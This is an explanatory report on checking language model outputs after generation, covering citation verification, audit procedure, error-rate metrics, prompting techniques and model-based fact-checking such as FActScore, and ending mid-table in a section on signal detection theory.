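# Auditing language model outputs from outside after they are generated

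## What it means to audit an output from outside

A language model's output is the text it writes in reply to a request, such as a medical answer, a report, software or a mathematical proof. To audit an output is to check it after it has been generated, and the audit is external when the auditor is outside the system that wrote it. The auditor can be a person, an ordinary program such as a database lookup, or a second language model. The word and the procedure come from accounting and quality management. The international standard, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a developer's governance, to models before release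 and to the applications built on them. An output audit covers only a single output, such as one answer or one proof.

A reader might ask a model how well the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 have held up, request only papers from the past five years, and get a fluent paragraph with five citations. This example is hypothetical except for one citation, which comes from a real answer reproduced in *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026). In that answer, a model said vaccine efficacy was about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an identifier from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The identifier belongs to a real article, but that article is an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines. The figure is still roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its prose.

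The reader did not write the paragraph and cannot see how the model arrived at it. She can still open the five links, compare each title with the page behind it, search each paper for the figure credited to it, check the dates against her request, and look for contradictions in the paragraph. Most of these checks take more patience than expertise. It is harder to check whether a figure is right, and she cannot reliably tell from the text alone which model wrote the paragraph.

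### Five meanings of integrity

An output has integrity if it is what it claims to be. The vaccine paragraph makes several such claims, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

A statement is true if it matches the world, and supported if its source backs it up. Whether the vaccines kept most of their efficacy does not depend on what the paragraph cites. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a common test for support. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". One example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph never gives his age, but it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album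 came out, because the reader can subtract. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test, so a false statement passes if the source makes the same mistake, and the vaccine figure fails although it is roughly right.

A cited source must exist before it can support a claim, and which of these two conditions fails seems to depend a good deal on whether the model can search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without web access could supply a missing reference in biomedical passages. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four indexes; for the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. The agents that Jeong tested could query biomedical databases, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to resolve. But by one judging model's estimate,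 15.9% of the citations that did resolve led to a paper that did not support the claim (the estimate from a judge in another model family was 10.6%). *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored reports by 14 models with web search on whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 93.7% and 47.7%. The judging model behind the last score counts "uncertain" as failure, so part of the shortfall may come from cases it could not decide rather than from errors in the reports.

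A careful reader can catch some contradictions without consulting any outside source, such as a paragraph that gives a figure as 91% in its first sentence and 95% in its last. Others appear only when the reader looks up a source. Topaz and colleagues found one reference that paired the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) treats contradictions as a separate type of defect from factual errors and missing functions, and planted all three types in test documents and programs to see which a reviewer would find.

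Compliance is whether the output does what the request asked, and a model can comply while its output gets worse in ways that matter to the reader. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) told four older models, working without search, to cite only papers from a given span of years. At most 2.6% of references fell outside the span, so an auditor who checked only the dates would have passed nearly all of them. But the share of Claude Sonnet's references that a database lookup could confirm dropped from 38.1% to 11.9%.

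The remaining meaning is checking whether the output came from the model named on the label. A provider could substitute a cheaper model, and the customer sees only text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an auditor who sends requests that look like any other customer's and then requires the provider to prove how it computed the responses. Researchers can also be unsure which model they are using. When Song had documents reviewed by a model other than the one that wrote them, Song logged the name of the model requested but had no confirmation of which model answered.

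Related work also uses the word "integrity" in senses that don't describe a property of a finished paragraph. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists the security of a system against tampering, the accuracy of training data and the professional ethics of engineers. It adds its own sense, which concerns a model's reasoning process. In ISO's guidelines, integrity is a virtue of the auditor.

### Before the output exists, and after

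The generator is the model together with its prompt (all the instructions and context it receives) and any tools it can use. Elicitation by prompting changes those instructions or that context to try to get a better output. For the vaccine question, it might mean pasting in the relevant papers or telling the model to leave out any reference it cannot identify with certainty. All of this happens before the model writes the paragraph. Such changes can make the output much better or much worse. The span of years that Zhao and colleagues imposed did great damage, while a request for a survey of the literature raised Claude Sonnet's confirmed share from 38.1% to 47.5%.

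In an external audit, a librarian, a lookup program or another company's model examines the finished text. Self-review also happens after the output is generated, but the model that wrote the text does the checking, as when a reader types "check your references" into the same conversation and the model goes over its own paragraph. A fresh session of that model, given the paragraph without the earlier conversation, is a borderline case because it is outside the conversation but still has any weaknesses that training left in the model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this arrangement with review in the original session.

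In this report, an "external" audit is one done from outside the model that generated the output. Auditors in other fields usually mean outside the organisation. Under ISO's definitions, an organisation that audits itself conducts an internal, or first-party, audit, while its customers conduct second-party audits and independent bodies conduct third-party audits. A developer's audit of its own model's answers with a separate checking program is therefore external in this report's sense but internal in ISO's.

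### The steps of an audit

The current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sets out the stages of an audit in order: scope and criteria, evidence, findings, conclusions, a report and a follow-up. An audit of one paragraph can follow the same order, with one step added at the start.

The added step is to save the exact paragraph with its references and the date, because the same request may return different references tomorrow. The copy also has to be complete, and an incomplete one is easy to miss because a digital fingerprint of half a page is still a valid fingerprint. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification provider that kept fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the reading might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading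 had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit.

The auditor then chooses a standard, and that choice can decide the result. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and an identifier led to that same paper. Claude Opus 4.6 met this standard in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%. When the journal, year and authors also had to match, the figures fell to 54.6% and 19.9%. Most of the errors were in the author lists, where models typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. In its guidance *The five elements*, the British accountancy institute ICAEW calls for criteria that allow reasonably consistent evaluation. An auditor could meet this requirement by asking "Does the cited paper report an efficacy of 91%?" but probably not by asking "Is this a good answer?"

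Once the standard is set, the auditor gathers evidence by looking up the identifiers, opening the papers and finding the passages. ISO asks for evidence that others can verify, and accepts samples because auditors have limited time. She can check five references in full, but for a report with several hundred she would probably have to check a random sample.

Each claim then receives a verdict under each standard. It is verified if the evidence meets the standard, rejected if the evidence fails it, and unresolved if the evidence does not decide. A program can apply the same scheme. Zhao and colleagues compared every generated reference with the closest database records and computed a score

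$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement on the year and *v* the similarity of the journal or conference name. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the paper existed, and a score below 0.60 that the model had fabricated it. Anything between stayed unresolved: a reference with the right title, year and journal but no author in common scores 0.80. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 turned out to be fabricated and 4 real, and 15 remained undecided. An auditor with only two verdicts available would have had to guess at all 35.

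The auditor also records what she checked, what she checked it against, and what she found, so that someone else can repeat the work. Reviews by language models need the same records. Song checked the records of 900 such review sessions and found one run in which 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song dropped the run because nobody could show that a model had produced those findings.

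The last step is deciding how to act on the findings. ICAEW distinguishes between the party responsible for the information, the party that checks it, and the intended users who rely on it. When a reference is bad, the decision is mostly up to the users. They can delete the sentence, look for a better source, or send the findings back to the generator and ask for a new paragraph, in which case the audit becomes part of the next prompt.

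### Counting an auditor's mistakes

Auditors make mistakes too, by missing errors and by raising false alarms. In an invented example, an auditor checks 200 references, five from each of 40 answers, and someone later establishes the truth about each one.

| | Wrong references | Correct references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as wrong | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

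The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the auditor flags. An auditor that flags 40 of 50 errors has a detection rate of 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the auditor flags as wrong. If it flags 15 of 150 correct items, that rate is 10%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, which here is 40 of 55, or about 73%. Researchers often combine detection rate and precision into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 76% here.

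Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same auditor checks 200 references from a better generator and only 10 are wrong, then at unchanged rates she flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 correct ones. Her precision falls to about 30%, so most of her flags are now false even though she works as well as before.

The detection rate has a different weakness because measuring it requires knowing about the errors nobody flagged. Someone who commissions an audit can check the flags to learn its precision, but can't see the errors it missed. Song therefore planted 150 known errors in 30 documents and programs before asking any model to review them.

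A program's measured detection rate depends on whether unresolved verdicts count as flags. In a hand-checked sample of 100 references, Zhao and colleagues judged 45 to be fabricated. Their program had labelled 29 of these "fabricated" and the other 16 "unresolved". Its detection rate is therefore 64% if only "fabricated" counts as a flag, and 100% if "unresolved" counts too. Counting both labels also raises the number of false alarms from 2 to 6 among the 37 real papers. The sample was not random, so these percentages are weak evidence about other references.

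### Independence, and where the views part

An auditor has context independence if it has not seen the conversation that produced the output, and model independence if it is a different model from the generator. It has organisational independence if the audited party does not choose, pay or control it, or control the publication of its findings. Song's four-part scheme includes the first two kinds, and Ghanem and Al-Bander grade organisational independence on a scale. An auditor can have one kind without another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two companies can be technically, managerially and financially separate, as the engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires, and still license the same model and inherit the same blind spots.

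People who want trustworthy outputs disagree about where to put the effort. Some would put it into prompting, since writing a better request takes little effort and may prevent errors that an auditor would otherwise have to find. Others would give the finished output to a second language model, which can read far more than any human staff. More sceptical people want software to settle whatever a fixed rule can settle, by looking up identifiers, running tests and checking proofs, and would leave only the rest to model judgment. Others study where an output came from, which none of these checks establish. And some want human auditors, with public samples so that outsiders can repeat the check. Few people hold only one of these views. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether a model can find the errors in its own output, and whether a different model errs in different places or shows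 correlated errors, which are mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. They also disagree about whether the auditor should see the original request, which helps in judging compliance but may also lead the auditor to adopt the generator's assumptions. Finally, they disagree about who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can keep the findings from the public.

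## The case for improving outputs by prompting

The reader who asked about COVID-19 vaccines could have worked on her prompt instead of the five links. She could have pasted in the trial reports, told the model to answer only from them, and asked it to quote the sentence that supports each figure. None of this requires a second model, a database or anyone's permission.

Prompting also requires few resources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on getting models to back their text with evidence, reports that 78% of the studies relied on prompting, and attributes this to its flexibility and low overhead. Preventing errors also has an advantage over detecting them, because auditors miss some errors and a reader may act on an answer before the audit is finished.

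An auditor also can't add some qualities that an output lacks. If the reader cares about hospital admissions and the model writes about mild infections, every sentence might be true and well sourced, but an auditor can only report that the paragraph answers the wrong question. Someone then has to ask again with a better request. The same is true of an explanation written at the wrong level, or one that leaves out the most important trial.

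A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and the text it has written so far. Prompting techniques change that input but not the model. An instruction therefore can't supply a fact the model never learned, though a pasted document can. Prompts that make a model criticise and rewrite its own draft, such as Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, start from a finished output, so they count as self-review.

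### Asking for reasoning steps

The best-known technique, chain-of-thought prompting, adds a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model then writes out its steps, which become part of the text from which it computes its final answer, so it can work out a subtotal and use it later.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested this on grade-school maths problems. On a sample of 100, GPT-4o got 88% right with the question alone, 93% with the step-by-step line, and 97% when Khan added rules against using outside knowledge. One problem called for 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests stay away. Without the rules, GPT-4o discounted for the absent guests twice and bought too few bags. But on the model that Khan calls gpt-5, the same rules lowered accuracy over 1,317 problems, from 96.36% with the step-by-step line alone to 94.00%.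 This evidence is weak because Khan ran each problem once, the GPT-4o gain from the rules amounts to four problems, and the label given for gpt-5 carries a date in October 2024, well before that model's public release.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which 95 models did 87 tasks on real clinical text, such as extracting diagnoses from patient records. Asking for steps and then the answer, rather than the answer alone, lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while none of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2. The direction of the effect held when the researchers reworded the prompts in four ways for four of the models. The relative loss also grew with the length of the reasoning, in a comparison of both prompts on the same items. Much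 of this work consists of finding facts in a messy record, so the steps probably involve little calculation and many chances to garble a fact.

In other studies, the effect of asking for reasoning depends on the model. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these prompts, GPT-5-mini more often declined to give a solution. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) compared 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions and found no statistically significant gain from asking for an analysis before the answer. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so users who add this instruction may often be asking for something the model already does.

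### Supplying the source and asking for quotations

Pasting in a document gives the model facts it might otherwise get wrong. Telling it to use only that document is a separate step that changes how much it relies on the document rather than on its training. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested this instruction by planting invented facts in Balzac's novels, which no model could have known beforehand. They asked four models about the text, with and without telling them to say when the answer was not there.

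Adding the instruction to the prompt raised ChatGPT-5-mini's score for avoiding fabrication from 74.1% to 89.8%. But its score for finding facts that were in the text fell from 96.4% to 90.3%, and from 89% to 72% when the text filled the model's context window. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.5 points on avoiding fabrication and lost only 0.7 on finding facts. The average scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by less than a point. Users who add the instruction to their prompts have to test it to know which of these results they will get.

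The instruction also works less well when the material conflicts with a model's prior knowledge. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), models drew up business processes from descriptions and event logs, some of which departed from usual practice. Strictly instructing the models to keep to the input reduced clear cases of invention from 27 to 13 for descriptions and from 20 to 10 for logs. OpenAI's o3 improved markedly, but grok-3-fast kept inventing steps.

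An answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies the name of an office's previous holder from an old passage. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models each received a correct passage and a misleading one, on questions they could answer from the correct passage alone. They chose the right answer 98.92% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 94.82% of the time when instructed to stay faithful to the context. The instruction changed several things at once, including how readily the models declined to answer, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

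Asking for quotations goes further, because the output then includes some of the evidence for its claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and sections of four medical guidelines, and asked for a word-for-word quotation after every claim. A program checked that the quotations were real, and a judging model checked whether they covered the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations covered every detail in only 37.1%. GPT-5.4's quotations covered every detail in 75.6%.

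The researchers then changed one phrase in the prompt, replacing a request for "a SHORT verbatim passage" with a request for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". Among claims with a genuine quotation, the share with full support rose by 11.3 points on average. Over all claims, the share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Some of Opus 5's gain may be luck, since two reruns with the original wording gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Measured against the average of its three runs with that wording, the gain is about 13 points instead of 17. That is still a large gain from changing one phrase, and probably the best result for prompting among these tests. GPT-4.1-mini produced fewer usable quotations under the new wording, and its share fell from 13.2% to 8.3%.

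Quotations can be added after an output is generated. When a second model searched the guideline sections for the missing support, Opus 5's share rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

A more extreme prompt tells the model to build its answer from the source's own sentences. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 select the relevant sentences and put them in order. Its average faithfulness score was 91.0%, compared with 71.9% when the prompt asked for attribution. But the automated measures behind that score test whether the source supports the text, so a copied sentence passes almost automatically. They don't show whether the answer was useful to the person who asked.

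### Permitting "I don't know"

A model that may decline can hold back its weakest answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions that are mostly about obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini answered them with no extra instruction, then with permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain. A third prompt asked for a stated confidence, set out some principles of honesty, and announced a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. Converted into outcomes per 1,000 questions, the reported rates come to roughly this:

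| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| "I don't know" permitted | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| Confidence, principles and payoffs | 364 | 200 | 436 |

Permission to decline to answer removed 453 wrong answers and 227 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the reader than no answer. Llama 3 8B, given the same permission, answered 2 questions in 1,000.

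Under the announced payoffs, a model should answer only when its probability *p* of being right is above 0.7, because answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average and declining is worth 0.4. A model that estimated its chances accurately and followed this rule would be wrong in fewer than 30% of the answers it gave, but GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5%. Zong and colleagues prefer the third prompt because it keeps many more right answers. That seems reasonable, but plain permission to decline scores higher on the announced payoffs (446 points against 338). The two score almost the same if declining is worth nothing.

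In some tests, prompting models to abstain had smaller drawbacks. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from answering any question for which it lacked evidence, but also made it decline 10% of the questions it could have answered. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also reports that a suitable system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) made models abstain more often without making their abstentions much less appropriate.

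A model can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had a similar effect, so the models were reacting to the presence of an extra option at least as much as to its meaning. An extra option made little difference on four-option multiple-choice questions.

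When the researchers removed the option to skip, the models got about 66% of the skipped problems right. Ling and colleagues interpret this as bias rather than inability. That seems too strong, because guessing alone would score 50%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 66% means it knew about a third of the answers and was right to skip the rest.

### Setting format and scope

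People often need an answer in a fixed format that other software can read, such as JSON. They can request the format in the prompt or enforce it with software that blocks any token that would break the format. Either method may reduce accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free answers with answers in four formats on maths, science and logic problems. Across six models with publicly available weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the request. The other six recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and reformatted afterwards.

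*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to enforcement instead. In its tests of three models, requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. With so few models, the two findings may differ only because of which ones each team picked. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths fell to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, where it wrote no reasoning first. An interface that leaves no room for reasoning can cancel any gain from the step-by-step instruction.

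Limiting scope can cause problems, as the date restriction that Zhao and colleagues imposed did. Asking for fewer citations might still help. Onweller and colleagues found that models that cited more sources tended to have a smaller share of their claims supported by those sources. But they compared different companies' models, and a fair test would ask one model for ten citations and then for thirty.

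### Preventing errors and certifying their absence

Researchers know about all these effects only because they checked finished outputs against an answer key or a source. A better prompt might cut the share of wrong claims from two in five to one in five, but the paragraph would look the same to its reader.

To certify that errors are rare, someone has to check a sample. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, that chance drops below 5% at *n* = 299, so finding no errors in about 300 outputs would support the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided the checker misses nothing. Neither the wording of the prompt nor the model's own account of its output can replace those checks. When Ling and colleagues asked their models why they had chosen "Unknown", the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that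 the question was unanswerable, though every question had an answer.

A prompt gives less assurance to a reader who didn't write it. A hospital might tell patients that its assistant must quote the guidelines word for word. Claude Haiku 4.5 had that instruction in the test by Zhang and colleagues, and 31% of its citations failed the word-for-word check. The hospital could also change its instructions without telling anyone. Quotations help because a third party can check them, but the assurance comes from that check.

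### Whether better models shrink the remainder

Defenders of prompting can reply that the remaining errors are temporary, because if models keep improving, a good prompt will soon leave too few errors to justify paying an auditor. Some of the evidence supports this. The stronger models in the test by Wu and colleagues lost less from step-by-step prompts, newer commercial models avoid most of the loss caused by formatting, and models released in 2026 invented fewer references than older ones in the study by Topaz and colleagues.

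But measured error rates are still high. In the guideline test, where every model was given the relevant text, GPT-5 mini scored best under the original prompt, at 78.3%, which leaves more than a fifth of its claims without full support. The newer and larger Claude Opus 5 did far worse, partly because it packed more detail into each claim. Among the research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 did best when claims were checked against sources, at 77%, while OpenAI's models ranged from 39% to 59%. Many of the claims that lacked support may still be true. Several of the other tests used small models, and stronger ones may well recall obscure facts better than GPT-5 mini does.

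If errors do become rarer, fewer readers will encounter one, but showing that errors are rare will take more work. Supporting the claim that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors, ten times as many as for one in 100.

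## The case for using a second language model as auditor

Having people make those 3,000 checks would be slow and expensive. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers to check short biographies by language models against Wikipedia. On average, a biography had 110 to 155 words, contained 26 to 41 separate facts and cost about $4 to check, so checking 3,000 of them would cost about $12,000. Technical material takes far longer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single claim in a research report can take hours to verify, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. Professional checkers are also scarce. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 count in which more than 400 fact-checking organisations worldwide completed only about 110,000 checks a year.

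This shortage is the main argument for giving the finished output to a second language model. Another is that checking can be easier than writing. A model writing the vaccine paragraph has to find the right trials, report their results correctly and choose what to include, while an auditor checking one of its sentences needs only that sentence and the right page. In *SAFE* (unrelated to Google's system of that name), Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a small model to check each step of an answer against supplied passages while another model wrote it. The checker had 8 billion parameters, the generators had 4 to 14 billion, and accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points. But the checker had been trained on 11,500 examples of this task and also advised the generator on corrections, so checking alone may not explain the gain.

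A model that does a task well can still be bad at auditing another model's work on it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave Kimi-K2.5 questions with a cue that most people had chosen a particular wrong option. It answered 87.5% correctly on its own, but when it reviewed another model's reasoning on such questions, only 40% of its final answers were correct.

Model auditors can also interpret prose that fixed rules can't. In one FActScore biography, a model wrote that an actress had appeared in several successful films, including *Zero*, which Wikipedia describes as a commercial failure. A program that compares words would find the film's title in both texts and miss the contradiction.

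Supporters of this approach usually want the auditor to be a different model from the generator. One reason is that in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), the models that agreed more with their own earlier outputs also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes physicians had confirmed. A different model may still share some of the generator's errors.

### Auditing one paragraph claim by claim

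The usual procedure goes back to FActScore. Min and colleagues split each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, because a sentence is often only partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts. In 2024, Google's SAFE extended the method from Wikipedia to web search. *LLMpedia* (2026) traces this line of work forward to VeriScore, another 2024 system that many researchers now use for comparison.

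A short biography of Mary I of England in FActScore can show how the steps work. It says she reigned from July 1553 until her death and was the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon. The annulment of her parents' marriage put her status in doubt and removed her from the succession. When her half-brother, Edward VI, became king in 1547, Mary had to endure the "humiliation of being declared illegitimate".

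The auditor begins by splitting the paragraph into claims, such as "Catherine of Aragon was Henry VIII's first wife". A careless split can change the meaning. If the original sentence says when Mary had no place in the line of succession, but the extracted claim leaves out the time, a page about the later act of Parliament that restored her would seem to refute a correct sentence. Such distortions may be rare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses and found only one that misstated the original.

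There is less agreement on how finely to split a response into claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several auditors on the same responses, which averaged 465 words. SAFE extracted 94 claims per response and VeriScore extracted 34. Two auditors can therefore report different scores even if they agree about every fact. *EAVer* (2026) scores the split separately from the verdicts and penalises both missing and surplus claims.

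Next, the auditor rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "Her half-brother succeeded their father" has to become "Edward VI, the half-brother of Mary I of England, succeeded Henry VIII". If the rewrite says only "Mary", a search may return pages about Mary II of England or Mary, Queen of Scots. Thirteen of the 410 claims checked by hand still needed context.

The auditor then looks for evidence. FActScore's automated version retrieves five passages from the biography subject's Wikipedia page. If the date of Edward's accession appeared only on Edward's own page, this auditor would find no support for a correct claim. Most errors seem to arise at this step. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their best auditor and attributed 70% to passages with no direct evidence either way, 17% to a distracting passage and 7% to claims that needed context. Absences are especially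 hard to establish because an auditor has to read a whole page to confirm that an actor was not in a film.

Retrieving more text does not necessarily help an auditor detect unsupported sentences. In the *ElementCheck* tests, GPT-4o-mini detected only 16% of them with 10 search snippets per sentence, 11% with 20 snippets, and 9% with passages from full web pages. The detection rate rose to 52% when the auditor rewrote the uncertain parts of a sentence as new claims and ran a second search for those.

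The auditor must then judge whether the evidence supports the claim. A history page may confirm that Mary was legally illegitimate without mentioning humiliation, and an auditor may pass the claim because most of it is supported. A model's prior beliefs can also outweigh the evidence. One of FActScore's auditors accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, though Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

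The last step combines the verdicts into a score. For an output *y* with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source *C*, FActScore is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

which is the share of facts that the source supports. Every fact has the same weight and omissions cost nothing. The biography of Mary scores well, but it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by compiling a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measuring how many of them the answer covers.

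How an auditor counts undecided claims also changes the score. Suppose it finds 9 claims supported, 1 refuted and 2 with too little evidence to decide. The share of supported claims is 75% if all 12 count, but 90% if the undecided ones are left out, as they are in one of the scores in *LLMpedia*.

### How well the verdicts match human labels

The FActScore abstract reports an error rate below 2% for its automated auditor. That figure is the difference between the average scores that the auditor and human checkers give a generator, so opposite mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and an auditor misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 supported claims. Its score of 70% is exactly right, even though it missed a third of the unsupported claims and a third of its flags are wrong.

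When ChatGPT audited biographies by PerplexityAI, a generator with web search, its average score was 72.3%, close to the human average of 71.5%. But its F1 for identifying individual unsupported claims was only 65.8%, compared with 87.5% on biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model that made far more errors. An auditor like this may be good enough to rank generators, but a reader who wants to know which sentences to delete needs accurate individual verdicts.

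Newer systems often get individual verdicts wrong. Wang and colleagues tested them on 5,020 sentences with labels derived from human judgments, and on two sets of scientific text. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct sentences that the auditor passes. A coin toss would score 50%. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE averaged 53.5% and VeriScore 64.5%. Wang and colleagues' own system, ElementCheck, averaged between 64.8% and 70.4%, depending on which of five models it used.

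SAFE may do better with a stronger model, but it was too expensive to test with one. ElementCheck's lead over VeriScore also depends partly on which sentences each system judged. On 2,468 sentences that both judged, VeriScore scored 74.4% and ElementCheck 73.8%.

VeriScore seems more reliable when it labels a claim "supported" than when it labels one "unsupported". For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. If a reader deleted every claim labeled "unsupported", about a third of the deleted claims would be supported.

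Research reports need a more thorough auditor, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over several papers. Huang and colleagues built one that reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, asks follow-up questions about each, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. On claims from such reports, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE. Part of this lead may come from the labels, which the researchers had revised in response to arguments from model auditors, including their own.

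Specialists with PhD-level expertise first labelled claims in their own fields, including hidden tests with known answers. They got only 60.8% of the tests right, which is why the labels were revised. About four in five of the test claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored around 80%. When the specialists then judged arguments from successively stronger model auditors, their accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9%. Some of the rise may come from looking at the same claims again. Still, the specialists' initial score means that a model's disagreement with a human label is weak evidence against the model when the material is this hard.

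### Telling errors apart and being willing to flag them

An auditor can lower its false-alarm rate by getting better at recognising errors or by flagging fewer items overall. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose the auditor gives each item a suspicion score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct items and on a higher value, *d′*, for wrong ones. The auditor flags every item whose score exceeds a threshold *k*.

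The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0 and *z*(0.80) ≈ 0.84. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct items above the threshold, which gives *z*(*F*) = −*k*. The detection rate *H* is the share of wrong items above it, which gives *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *k*. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

This is the distance between the two curves, and it measures how well the auditor discriminates between wrong and correct items. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is *k* − *d′*/2, or

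$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

At *c* = 0, the share of wrong items the auditor misses equals the share of correct items it flags. A higher *c* means the auditor flags items less readily. The two invented auditors below each check 50 wrong and 150 correct references.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Errors missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 10 | 57% |
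| Auditor B | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.70 | 0.33 | 15 | 66% |

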